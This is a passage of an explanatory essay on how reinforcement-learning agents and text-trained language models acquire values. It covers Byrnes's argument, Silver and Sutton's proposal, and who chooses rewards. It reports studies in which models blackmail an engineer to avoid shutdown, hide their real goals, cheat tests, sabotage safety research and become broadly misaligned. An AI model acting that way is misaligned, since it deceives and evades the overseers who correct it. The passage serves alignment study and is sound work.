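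Knowing whether an agent seeks reward is not enough to tell whether it is safe. A commenter on the essay *Physics of RL* suggested that a fitness agent could seize control of its own reward signal, force its user to exercise, or suggest helpful routines. An agent that wants only for its user to take more steps, not reward, could still force the user to exercise. The author replied that a reward-seeker could also behave as intended.

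### Why knowing people might not mean caring about them

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton's agents to treat people purely as means. He asks the reader to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed standing in a queue and then getting ice cream. An observer learns what Ahmed wants, and that queuing leads to ice cream. This gives the observer a reason to queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. It gives no reason at all to want Ahmed to have any. The full argument has four premises:

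1. An agent that learns to predict people acquires facts about what they want and feel.
2. These facts affect its choices only through something it already wants.
3. What it wants comes from its rewards.
4. Rewards such as heart rate and profit don't make another person's welfare matter for its own sake.

If all four are true, the agent will help people while that serves its goals and stop when it doesn't. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to believe because more than 95% of humans have built-in social drives. Most people feel for others and want to fit in, so when they watch someone they admire, they pick up a motive along with the facts. But people can also learn the facts without the motive. Hunters and soldiers, for example, use their understanding of what another creature is thinking to kill it.

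Language models can also mislead people's intuitions here. A pretrained model copies human behaviour directly, without needing a reason to. Byrnes argues that a person or an embodied agent can't copy behaviour this way, because predicting what someone else will say is a different task from moving one's own mouth. People imitate when they want to. Someone may try skateboarding after an admired friend takes it up, but may be put off if an enemy does.

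The second premise is convincing, but the third is less so. The agent in the chest game came to pursue keys, which had never earned it a reward. A fitness assistant's reward tends to rise when its user is healthy and cheerful, so the assistant might come to value the user's health and cheerfulness for their own sake. Goal misgeneralisation could therefore produce concern for the user by accident. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward and errors in what the agent learns from it could cancel out, but he sees no reason to expect this.

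Continued learning would also work against any concern for the user that arose by accident. Each time the assistant let a tired user rest and the step count suffered, training would weaken whatever had led it to do so. Such concern would last longest where kindness and reward rarely conflict, which is also where it would least affect the assistant's behavior.

### Designing a reward that produces concern

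Byrnes hopes that a safe reward function can be found because human brains seem to have one that produces compassion at least some of the time. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and devote the rest to how to maximise it. He sees a similar gap in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards but largely ignore what it finds rewarding. He wants researchers to work out how social drives arise in the brain and write something comparable in code.

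He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. A reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. A companion piece, *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Rewards based on heart rate, profit or exam results are behaviourist in this sense, as are most rewards in the research literature.

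Byrnes thinks compassion works differently. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. He would refuse because he would know that the aliens were suffering, and that thought would be as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. The penalty comes from the thought, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding out.

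He suggests how a brain could achieve this. Simple inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and they train a second system to recognise thoughts about people. The second system keeps working at all times but learns only when somebody is physically present, so getting away with things doesn't gradually teach people that an absent friend's suffering is harmless.

A fitness assistant built this way would receive a penalty as soon as it believed its user was exhausted, even if no sensor or rating showed the exhaustion. Developers would have to find the belief about exhaustion among everything the agent has learned, as with Everitt and colleagues' remedy for tampered sensors. A detector that stops learning could also miss forms of distress that were absent from its training data. Byrnes presents the brain mechanism as a hypothesis and says he has no complete solution.

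In February 2026, Byrnes extended the argument to all very capable AI in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He sees only two practical ways for an AI to find the actions needed to run a company for years. It can copy skilled people, or it can search for whatever brings about a desired result. Copying people also carries over their restraint, but search doesn't, and he argues that going far beyond human knowledge requires search.

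A commenter objected that a model could first imitate people, then learn to pursue results while keeping human-like goals. Byrnes replied that the influence of the human text would fade over a long period of independent discovery. The o3 snapshots offer slight support for his view, since the model became more attentive to its grader as training went on. But that run included no safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the original restraint developers could preserve.

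### When cooperation pays

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton questioned why people expect future AIs to be terrible and uncooperative before any exist. An agent can find cooperation worthwhile without caring about people, especially if it will deal with the same people again.

A business agent might earn 3 a week from honest trade with a supplier. It could cheat and make 10 at once, but the supplier would then leave and the agent would earn nothing more. With a weekly discount factor of γ, honest trade is worth 3 ÷ (1 − γ), which exceeds 10 when γ is above 0.7 and reaches 30 when γ is 0.9. The long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want would therefore make this agent more trustworthy.

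The result depends on the supplier being able to notice and leave. If the agent could seize the supplier's business, gaining 10 at once and 5 in every later week, cheating would be better at any discount factor. Byrnes illustrates this with the European colonisation of the Americas, where trade would have benefited the Europeans but conquest benefited them more. By contrast, working adults could take everything their frail retired parents own, but most don't, because they like having their parents around.

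Self-interest may be enough to make an agent behave well when customers can leave and courts can restrain it. Many people, for example, buy bread from a baker who doesn't care about them. But self-interest offers little protection against an agent that can hide its cheating or no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

### What Silver's simulations could reveal

In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver describes placing agents in simulations where they learn to achieve goals and work together. He says developers will be able to see how an agent treats others, including lesser intelligences. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm Lightspeed has invested in Silver's company, told WIRED that this may be a better way to build aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Byrnes would see that reduced dependence as a reason to think the approach is worse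 for alignment.

A well-designed simulation could help decide between them. Researchers could put a strong agent among weaker ones that have something it wants, then vary whether the weaker agents can retaliate, whether anyone would notice mistreatment, and whether kindness reduces the strong agent's reward. If the strong agent began exploiting the others once they could not retaliate, its earlier cooperation was probably self-interested. If it kept giving up reward to help agents that could do nothing for it, that would count against Byrnes's argument.

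The test would have to run for a long time. An agent that had always lived among others able to retaliate might keep cooperating out of habit, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right, until it discovered that it could benefit from exploiting them. Simulation also lets researchers give an agent overwhelming power and watch what it does, which nobody could safely try in the real world.

Good behaviour towards simulated minds might still not extend to people. In a discussion of *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes warns that an AI could feel compassion for other AIs and be indifferent to humans. Langosco and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. Its training had not shown whether it was following colour or shape. Similarly, training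 in a simulation without humans would not show whether an AI's good behaviour extends to them.

An agent might also behave well because it suspected it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Silver's agents might be less suspicious if they learned without human text, since they would not have read about AI testing. That advantage would shrink as they learned about the outside world, which they would need to do to be of much use there. The agents would also keep learning from new rewards after release, so one that had treated weaker minds well in the simulation could still learn to exploit its customers.

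## Values inherited from text and how their risks compare

Silver's agents would start without human text, but almost every general-purpose AI agent in use in 2026 is first trained on it. These agents therefore pick up habits of helping, flattering, bargaining or threatening before they receive any reward. The developer has less to teach when the habits are good, but bad habits may survive later training, and a carelessly designed reward can bring them out.

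### Many characters in one model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers. Continuing a nurse's letter or a racist pamphlet takes some grasp of how its writer thinks. The model can then imitate many characters, but it doesn't consistently act as any one of them. Asked for exercise advice, it might respond as a patient physiotherapist or as a drill sergeant from a novel.

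Later training picks out one character and adjusts it. Developers train the model on conversations in which an assistant is helpful and honest, then reward it for more answers of that kind. This makes the physiotherapist far more likely than the drill sergeant, though the model can still produce the other characters. In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, a researcher who has found several ways this training can go wrong, describes the model as simulating an assistant and further training as changing that assistant's personality.

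Training on very little data can bring back values that a model inherited from text. Evans's group trained a model on about 90 harmless facts, such as a liking for Wagner, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political aims, although the training data contained no politics. In another experiment, the group trained models to answer questions about birds using nineteenth-century names that are no longer common. Some of the models began to write in a period style, named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed old-fashioned views about gender. Evans says the group discovered this effect by accident.

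Anyone who screened those facts or bird names one at a time would have found nothing to remove. Harmful data can pass stricter screening too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model passed on its misalignment through sequences of numbers, even after researchers had filtered out numbers with known bad associations.

### What the models prefer

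The word "character" in this sense might be only figurative. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices were consistent enough with one another to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from the model receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which they would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders because answers can vary.

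From the choices, they calculated a mean score μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, using the formula

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 1 point more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If a model's answers were arbitrary, no set of scores would predict new ones well.

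The scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

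Consistent preferences can still be objectionable. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues estimated this ratio by fitting a curve to the model's choices about different numbers of lives in each country and finding which numbers scored equally. GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, so a developer would need thousands of comparisons to find the bias.

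Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' pretraining data overlaps, but they didn't test this. The similarity could also arise because companies use similar methods to train their assistants after pretraining. GPT-4o's willingness to wait for money also fits the idea of inheritance. It fell steeply over the first few months and more slowly after that, as people's does, whereas the textbook agent's discount factor reduces value by the same proportion at every step.

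More reassuringly, larger models mostly chose against outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force. But they also chose against large changes to their own preferences, which could make them harder to correct, although Mazeika and colleagues found no sign of models actively resisting correction. All these results come from choices between written descriptions, and a model may behave differently when it uses tools to carry out a task.

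### Stories about AI

Since the assistant is an AI, what a model has read about AIs may affect how it plays that role. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, that differed only in what they read about AI. The first read ordinary web text, and the second read web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read ordinary text plus millions of invented articles, stories and lecture notes, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

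They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second:

| What the model read | Bad choices, first group | Bad choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
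| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the 45% and 51% rates may partly reflect confusion, but the 9% rate can't be the result of guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm. It also suggests that developers would do better to add good examples than to hide bad ones, perhaps because a model that has never read about an AI in a high-stakes situation hasn't learned how to behave in one.

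The benefit lasted through the next stage of training, in which all four models learned to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which counts against the simple theory that models behave like the AIs described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in later training if a model has learned it clearly. They did not test reinforcement learning on outcomes, the kind of training that matters most for Silver and Sutton's proposal.

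Anthropic found signs of the same inheritance in a much larger model. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. Given tools and a dramatic situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in such a story. As evidence, the researchers reported that the model behaved considerably worse when they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude.

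Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. A set one twenty-eighth that size did equally well with examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

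In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic thinks Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models in invented situations, but they show that a developer can change inherited behaviour with more text, and that models learn more from reasons than from bare examples. A grounded reward conveys no reasons, so an agent that lost a point for blackmail might learn only to avoid getting caught.

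### A narrow lesson with a broad effect

Inherited characters can also make a model change in ways its training data would not suggest. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It praised Nazis and said that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of eight questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

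Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model responds to the intention the examples suggest, which is probably malicious when an assistant gives insecure code to a trusting beginner but not when it supplies the code for a class.

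A rough calculation with Bayes' rule shows why training on a narrow task might change a model's behavior on other tasks. Suppose pretraining has given the model three possible characters for the assistant, with the invented probabilities in the first column below. A helpful assistant would slip a security hole into its code 1% of the time, and each of the others would do so 80% of the time. The second column gives the probabilities after the model sees two insecure programs. The third gives them after it also sees five good answers on other subjects. The broadly malicious character would give a good answer 30% of the time, and the other two would do so 90% of the time.

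| Character | Before | After two insecure programs | After five good answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 97% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Broadly malicious | 2.9% | 96% | 9% |
| Malicious only when programming | 0.1% | 3% | 79% |

The two malicious characters explain the insecure code equally well, but the broadly malicious one is more likely because human writing contains many villains and few people who are malicious only toward programmers. Evans gives a similar explanation but warns that nobody fully understands the effect. Training also doesn't leave real models with a single character, and GPT-4o still answered most of the questions normally.

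Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found support for this inside a model. A model can learn a purely narrow form of bad behaviour, but only if the researchers add a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour. Without the penalty, the model learns the general form, which fits the data better, is harder to disturb and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text.

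At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified one of the characters. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The component with the strongest effect was one they labelled a "toxic persona". Artificially increasing its activity made the original model give malicious answers, and reducing it in misaligned models made such answers rarer. They found the components by studying the model's response to pretraining text, which suggests that the character existed before the model was trained as an assistant.

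Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. A grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code, and in many of these experiments the model became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a number and contains no description of a villain, so the model must have supplied most of the character itself. In its private reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

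The same researchers found that, after training on insecure code, about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment they could measure. This repair may not be complete, because good answers on other subjects make the helpful character more likely but the narrow saboteur even more likely, as the last column of the table shows. Evans's group saw this happen with a model trained on recipes that were all normal except those for fish and seafood, which contained poison. The model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when a user asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. According to Evans, good examples added afterwards can also leave misalignment that appears only in the original context.

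Emergent misalignment has already appeared by accident. AI companies make "helpful-only" models, which answer dangerous questions, to measure how much harm their systems could do without safeguards. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that several of these models, including a version of Claude Sonnet 4, were also somewhat misaligned in other ways, though their developers had only wanted them to help with any request.

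### Whether experience can correct inherited errors

Silver and Sutton's case against inheritance is that a model trained on the thinking of its time also learns that time's mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. With training data from 1,000 years ago it might have used God, and from 300 years ago, Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these by running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

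Silver told WIRED that a language model released in a world where everyone believed the earth was flat would retain that belief, even if it could improve its own code. This slightly understates what can be learned from text, because the writings of such a world might mention ships that disappear hull first over the horizon, and a good reasoner could infer from this that the earth is round. But many questions can be settled only by making new observations.

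Moral views usually combine a factual claim with a judgement about what matters. An agent trained on the letters of eighteenth-century sugar planters would pick up the claim that enslaved people suffer less from hard labour than their owners would, along with the judgement that enslaved people's suffering counts for little. Experience could refute the factual claim, since injuries and deaths are easy to observe, but no measurement would refute the judgement.

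A grounded reward could make things worse. If the agent's reward were a plantation's profit, it would learn more efficient ways to force people to work, and every good harvest would seem to confirm its methods. If its developers also included the workers' own reports of pain, another grounded signal, the agent would behave very differently. But the moral improvement would come from the developers' decision to count those reports, which they had to make before the agent could learn from them.

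Some inherited moral views depend mainly on facts. Someone who supports a harsh punishment only because they think it deters crime should change their mind if it doesn't, and an agent with access to crime figures could discover that it doesn't before its teachers did. Agents that learn from consequences could therefore remove a good deal of prejudice that rests on false beliefs, which is an advantage of the proposal.

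The argument about inherited errors omits that text also provides a way to correct them, because the writings of an age include its disagreements. A model trained on everything published in the eighteenth century would have learned from former slaves and abolitionists as well as planters, and its developers could train the assistant to reason more like the abolitionists. But the planters' view might still be more common, and the model with the old bird names shows how easily an outdated view can return.

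Silver and Sutton want an agent to "test its inherited assumptions against reality". The assumptions it inherits from human text include that one shouldn't lie, or drug a person to make them sleep. An agent rewarded for profit can test the rule against lying, and the vending-machine model that invented a competitor's price got the discount it asked for. Such a test shows whether following a rule is profitable, not whether the rule is right. Restraints learned from text could therefore be among the first assumptions that experience appears to disprove.

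### Rewards on top of text

Most leading models combine the two sources. Once a text-trained model has learned to act as an assistant, its developers train it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that have to pass tests. Reward hacking on these tasks can change how the model behaves elsewhere.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As Evans describes the experiment to 80,000 Hours, the model learned to cheat and became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, and then replied that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers gave it real work on a safety project, it sometimes tried to sabotage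 the research.

The grader had rewarded only the cheating. The rest of the behavior probably came from the pretraining text, in which people who cheat also tend to lie and resent being watched. This failure therefore needs both the reward and the text. Without the reward, a text-trained model would have had little reason to start cheating. An agent with no pretraining might cheat on every test, but it would have no concept of a cheater's character to adopt.

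The Anthropic researchers also found that they could prevent most of the damage with one change of wording, which was to tell the model during training that hacking the reward was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer became misaligned elsewhere. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, works in the same way as having the user say that the insecure code is for teaching a class. A good assistant might also cheat if cheating is allowed, so cheating is no longer evidence of bad character.

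Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and gave the model hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They measured misalignment with a range of scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor its thinking. In another, it could frame a human colleague to expand its own role at a trading firm. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never cheated.

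Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

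Other invented documents had the intended effect when they linked reward hacking to ethical opinions that the model had not previously associated with it. The model adopted those opinions as it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Interviewing the model before its reinforcement learning would have misled a developer about how that training would change it. This seriously limits what testing before release can show about an agent that keeps learning for years.

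The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. In another attempt to reproduce the Anthropic experiment, cited by Jose and Stastny, permission to cheat brought no measurable benefit. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied reward hacking on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Evans warns that inoculation, like good examples, can leave misalignment that returns in the original context.

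Permission also suits some tasks better than others. Cheating on a practice problem harms nobody, so a developer can honestly allow it. Telling a business agent that it may lie to suppliers might protect the rest of its character, but the suppliers would still be lied to. The developer would also have to foresee the cheating, but Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that people have not thought of.

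Text would probably influence the proposal's agents even if every reward came from measurements. The reward network has to process the user's conversations, and the obvious way to build one is to start from a language model. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that when one model judges another, the reward takes on the judge's blind spots and biases. A reward network that had picked up a preference for extreme thinness from text might count a user's dangerous weight loss as progress, even if the scales were accurate.

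### Comparing the two sources

| | Values learned from grounded rewards | Values inherited from text |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | The agent improves the metric and sacrifices whatever the metric leaves out | The assistant repeats a human prejudice or slips into a bad character |
| Visibility | Looks like success until someone checks an outcome that isn't in the reward | Often shows in conversation before release, but can hide behind a topic or a format |
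| Behaviour under more optimisation | The gap between metric and purpose tends to widen | Larger models have more consistent preferences, whether good or bad, and can be more prone to emergent misalignment |
| Ease of correction | Developers can change the reward and retrain, unless the agent has already done lasting harm or prevents the change | A few hundred examples can restore good answers, but the fault may survive in some contexts |
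| Whose values enter | Those of whoever chooses the signals and weights, and of anyone whose reports count | Those of the people whose writing fills the training data, and of the company that shapes the assistant |

Inherited failures are easier to recognise because they resemble human ones. People have long experience of bigots, flatterers and blackmailers, so testers can write scenarios to catch similar behaviour in a model. Few testers would have thought to check whether a traffic agent would leave its passengers parked on a slip road to keep the average speed high. Failures that resemble human ones can still be terrible, as when a model adopts Hitler's character.

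Failures inherited from text are also more likely to appear in many models at once. If Mazeika and colleagues are right that models from different companies grow more alike because they are trained on much the same text, a hospital that uses a second model to check the first may find the same prejudice in both. Flaws in rewards vary more, since an agent rewarded for improving a user's sleep will go wrong in different ways from one rewarded for profit. But this advantage would disappear if a company gave the same faulty reward to a million copies of an agent.

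Human text provides a kind of restraint that rewards such as heart rate and profit don't. A text-trained model has at least learned characters who care about others, and training can select one of them. If Byrnes is right that an agent trained only on such rewards would lack the social drives most humans are born with, it could develop concern for people only by accident. When an agent's metrics omit most of what its users care about, a decent character inherited from text may be the main protection for the things left out.

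It is unclear how long that protection lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning, but a study that Jose and Stastny cite found that the benefits of similar training often disappeared. OpenAI's o3 also became more responsive to its grader as training went on. All these training runs were short compared with the years of learning that Silver and Sutton envision. Byrnes expects the influence of human text to fade over those years.

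## Who sets the values

Somebody has to choose the signals an agent learns from, even when instruments produce the readings. Mathewson illustrates this with a simple reinforcement learning task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent earns more reward the longer the pole stays up, because the people who wrote the program decided that upright was good. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, several people and organisations would each make part of the decision about what to reward, some without knowing it.

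### A learner, a developer, a school and an exam board

In one of the chapter's examples, a user tells an agent, "help me learn Spanish", and the reward function returns the user's exam results. Suppose the user's son has married an Argentinian, and she wants to talk to her new in-laws. She uses the agent through a language school, which bought it from a developer. The school is the *operator*, the organisation that offers the agent to users and sets limits on what it can do.

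| Who | What they decide | Whether they know it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner, by stating a goal | What the agent should help with | Yes, but she may not know how the agent has interpreted her request | The developer and the school |
| The developer | Which signals the reward network can use, and how it interprets requests | Yes in general, but not for this learner | Courts and regulators, or customers who leave |
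| The exam board | What counts as good Spanish | Probably not | The developer, by using a different exam, or the board's own regulator |
| The school | Limits such as lesson length and permitted topics | Yes, but it may not see how they affect the reward | The developer, through its terms of use |
| The learner, by giving ratings | How the reward combines its signals from then on | Partly, since she may think she is only rating a lesson | The developer, who decides how much ratings count |

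When an agent plans a learner's language lessons to raise her exam result, the exam board has considerable influence over those lessons. Suppose the exam has four parts (reading, listening, writing and speaking), each marked out of 100, and an hour's practice adds 0.2 marks to her speaking score but 0.4 to any of the others. If each part counts for a quarter of the result, an hour of speaking adds 0.05 to her overall mark and an hour of anything else adds 0.1, so the agent avoids conversation. If the other three parts are weighted equally, speaking becomes the best use of an hour only when it counts for more than 40% of the result. A committee that raised its share from 35% to 45%, for reasons unrelated to AI, could change the lessons of every learner whose agent used that exam.

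The developer could overrule the board by adding another signal, such as the in-laws' reports of how a phone call went. The developer also decides how much and how quickly ratings can change the reward. This probably makes it the most powerful party, even though its staff will never have heard of this learner or her son.

Her ratings may have less effect than she expects, because they can't supply information that the agent doesn't receive. If the board reports only an overall mark, the agent can't learn from the exam how well she speaks. The reward network also receives her conversations with the agent, so it could learn to reward fluent speech. But if the school has turned off voice lessons to save money, the network won't receive any of her speech, and the school will have affected the agent's values without considering them.

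Earlier learners influence her lessons too. If the developer trained the reward network on the ratings of students who needed a certificate, the tutor will initially treat "learn Spanish" as "pass the exam". The tutor may also learn from its copies in other schools. Sutton told Patel that sharing knowledge between copies would bring huge savings, but warned that imported knowledge could contain "hidden goals" and change the agent that absorbs it. The tutor could therefore pick up priorities that nobody at its school chose.

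Silver and Sutton want an AI that people can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour a user wants. The aim is attractive for this learner, whose request harms nobody, and it would give her more say than a standard course does. But they don't explain who counts as the user when a school pays, a parent signs the contract and a fourteen-year-old takes the lessons. The parent may want good marks while the child wants to understand song lyrics. They also don't say who would refuse a user who wanted to pass the exam by cheating, a limit that someone other than the user would have to set.

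### People who have no rating to give

A person who uses an agent to learn something can at least complain about it. When a shop uses an agent to increase its profit, the owner states the goal and gives the ratings, but the shop's customers and competitors never agreed to that goal and may not know it exists.

A customer who pays an inflated price usually can't tell whether a cartel set it. One who suspects a cartel can shop elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the other shops belong to it. A competitor can see its sales fall but may not know whether the agent offered a better price or lied about the competitor's products. Either could go to a regulator or a court, which can overrule the owner, but only after someone has noticed the problem and gathered evidence.

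Mathewson points out that it matters ethically who designs a reward function and who has to live with the resulting behaviour, especially when these are different people. The customers in the vending-machine tests, for example, had no say in the models' target.

Silver and Sutton's proposal could take some account of people other than the user, since the distress they expect an agent to recognise need not be the user's. A business owner's agent that read customers' emails could detect their anger, but the owner's feedback would determine how much weight that anger got. The agent might learn to care about customers if the owner does, or learn that their anger is unimportant as long as they keep buying if the owner doesn't.

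### Sutton on values and control

When Patel asked what reward a general agent would have, Sutton said that "the reward function is arbitrary." In context, this describes the theory, which works with any reward, and doesn't imply that all rewards are equally good. Sutton went on to suggest that an agent should also get some reward for improving its understanding of its environment.

Even this reasonable suggestion would affect users who hadn't asked for it. An AI Spanish tutor with such a reward might try an odd teaching method on one learner just to learn the result. That learner might lose a month, though later learners could benefit from what the tutor discovered.

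Patel argued that people should give AI robust and "prosocial" values, much as parents do with children. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel answered that there probably aren't, but that parents who can't agree on the true morality still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton didn't object, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which he called a very important point.

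Patel's reply is good, because a developer has to choose a reward whether or not universal values exist. Sutton's own condition is also close to a universal value, and it is hard to meet, because the owner volunteered to use a profit-seeking agent but the shop's customers and competitors did not.

Sutton doubts that people can or should control the long-term future. He gave Patel an argument in four steps:

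1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton argues in four steps that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed ordinary people. Patel accepted all four steps but replied that successions can be good or terrible. He said that someone in Russia in the 1900s who wanted change would still have had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that it develop as one person or group wants. He would rather people work on their own goals and families.

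His four steps don't show that today's choices are unimportant. If AIs will one day hold power, the values they get from early training could matter more. Local goals also add up, so a million learners who each want to pass an exam could together change which kind of Spanish people speak, without any of them choosing to.

Sutton had gone further in 2023, in a session with Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas at a University of Toronto conference. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and that he asked who should have the authority to define an AI's goals. Sutton suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. People with different aims manage to live together, so he thought alignment between people and AI didn't have to be perfect either. He made an exception for some systems, such as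 self-driving vehicles.

Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of this and considered the question of who decides an AI's values a serious challenge. He also objected to how people discuss extinction risk, saying that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed. The claim seems wrong unless "exterminating" means wiping out a species on purpose. People hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, to extinction for food. An agent that harmed people while pursuing profit would be more like those hunters than like a deliberate exterminator.

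The Toronto talk is also hard to reconcile with the later chapter. If an AI may set its own goals, its users can't expect to direct it however they like. The two positions are consistent only if the assistants in the chapter are tools, like the self-driving vehicles, and the citizens are not. Sutton would then need a way to tell when an assistant that has been learning for years is no longer a tool.

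According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said in a June 2025 lecture in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He worries that central authorities will abuse their power or slow everything down, and that fear will divide groups that could have cooperated. He would rather change the world that AIs live in than change the AIs, because people raised where cooperation is irrational won't cooperate. Openmind, a research institute he co-founded, makes all its work freely available so that no country can control it.

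His worry about concentrated power is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal. A company that trained the reward network for a hundred million people would decide what "fitness", "learning" and "success" meant for all of them. Few governments have that much influence over daily life. Freely available research would help by letting more developers compete. A more decentralised version of the proposal could also let users choose who supplies the reward function. The woman with the Argentinian in-laws could pick one written by a cultural institute in Buenos Aires and keep it if she changed schools.

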